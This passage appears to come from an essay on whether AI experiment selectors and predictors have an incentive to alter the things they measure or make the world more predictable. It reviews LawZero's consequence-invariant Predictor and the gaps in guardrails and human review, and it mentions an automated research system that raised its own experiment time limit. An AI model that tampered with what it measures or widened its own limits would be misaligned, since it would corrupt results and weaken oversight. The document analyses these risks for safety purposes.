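They wrote that when the AI designs real experiments, designers must guard against attempts to tamper with "the sources of information gain". They proposed excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the AI reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect. They also warned that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

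If the AI reasoned about a world it can't affect, it would have one less reason to interfere, but it also couldn't foresee its own side effects. The 2025 proposal partly addresses this by having a second copy of the AI assess what would happen if people saw the first copy's answer.

### Predicting consequences without a reward for them

Later work on the Scientist AI, which the organization LawZero is developing, takes a different approach. In LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the central component, the Predictor, is never trained to act in the world.

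*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal version. The Predictor can model its own influence, because it can predict what would happen if someone released its answer. But its training has to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that no part of it rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Each training run uses a fixed set of data, so the Predictor gains nothing in the current run by manipulating how people collect future data.

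The rule also prohibits choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release. This would block the second layer of training that caused trouble in Krueger and colleagues' tests. However, later training runs can include data from earlier experiments, and developers will naturally keep using designs that seem to work. If they judged designs by how predictable the samples had become, they could bring the incentive back, though this is an inference.

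An example in the 2026 paper shows why predictive accuracy alone may not be enough. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published prediction, but is kept between 25 and 75 percent, so any prediction in that range becomes correct once published. If the Predictor were rewarded for accuracy after publication, it would do best to predict 25 or 75 percent, because the average surprisal would then be 0.811 bits, compared with 1 bit at 50 percent.

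In this example, a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot pull the marker from both sides towards a chosen point to the right of zero. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pull the marker towards zero, because that behavior is the same in the mirror image. This would keep the marker in a narrower range and so make the world more predictable. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't rule out a Predictor that stabilizes the world. The argument that it won't do so depends on the absence of any reward for stabilizing.

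When several predictions would each come true, ordinary software around the Predictor chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. Those rules could reintroduce the problem if they favored the most predictable outcome, but the preference would at least be visible in the code.

Their main theorem has little bearing on a spoiled sample. It limits the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too much despite the guardrail. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training error, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, but accept that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

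The argument is meant for harms that usually require many coordinated errors. Its example is a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Spoiling a sample, for example by shaking a test tube, might take only one error. The guardrail might also miss that error, because it checks for a harm that people have specified, and they are unlikely to have specified shaking a test tube.

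Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work. An automated laboratory that used the Predictor to propose and carry out experiments would be such an agent, so the guarantee for the Predictor would not cover the laboratory.

### Is the worry overstated?

For many selectors in use today, this is probably not a practical problem. The ability test by Gautheron and colleagues had flat preferences and could choose only from a list of trivia questions, so it could do nothing equivalent to fixing the sample's state. In other laboratories, a human can reject a strange proposal, and most scientists would notice if a machine treated every sample with a chemical that put the sample in state 0.

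These protections address different problems. Flat preferences remove the reason to seek a welcome result, but a selector with flat preferences still shakes the sample if its target is the final state. A limited list of actions works if the designers know what every action does to the subject, but if taking a measurement warms the sample, the harmful action is already on the list. Limits are also harder to enforce when a system writes its own procedures. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an automated research system that raised the time limit on its own experiments from two hours to four, although it was not choosing experiments by information gain.

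A human reviewer should catch obvious interference, especially if they ask which state the experiment is meant to measure, but they are less reliable when the proposal looks routine. For example, "Mix thoroughly before testing" is a normal instruction for many solutions, but it would destroy the information in this sample. A reviewer also can't reject a proposal over a side effect nobody knows about.

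I think the worry is weak for a selector that seeks information about a fixed fact, has flat preferences and has an accurate model of its own effects. According to the proofs, such a selector has no reason to make the answer easier, although it may still damage the sample to get a better reading. The worry is much stronger when the selector can change the target. An automated laboratory will often have targets of this kind, such as whether a culture is growing or a machine is working properly.

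A laboratory could test this with harmless samples whose original states it had recorded but hidden from the selector. The selector would have all three options, and the researchers would change only its objective. If it shook the samples when rewarded for information about their final state but not when rewarded for information about their original state, that would be evidence of an incentive to change them. If the samples changed by the same amount under both objectives, the change would more likely be a side effect.
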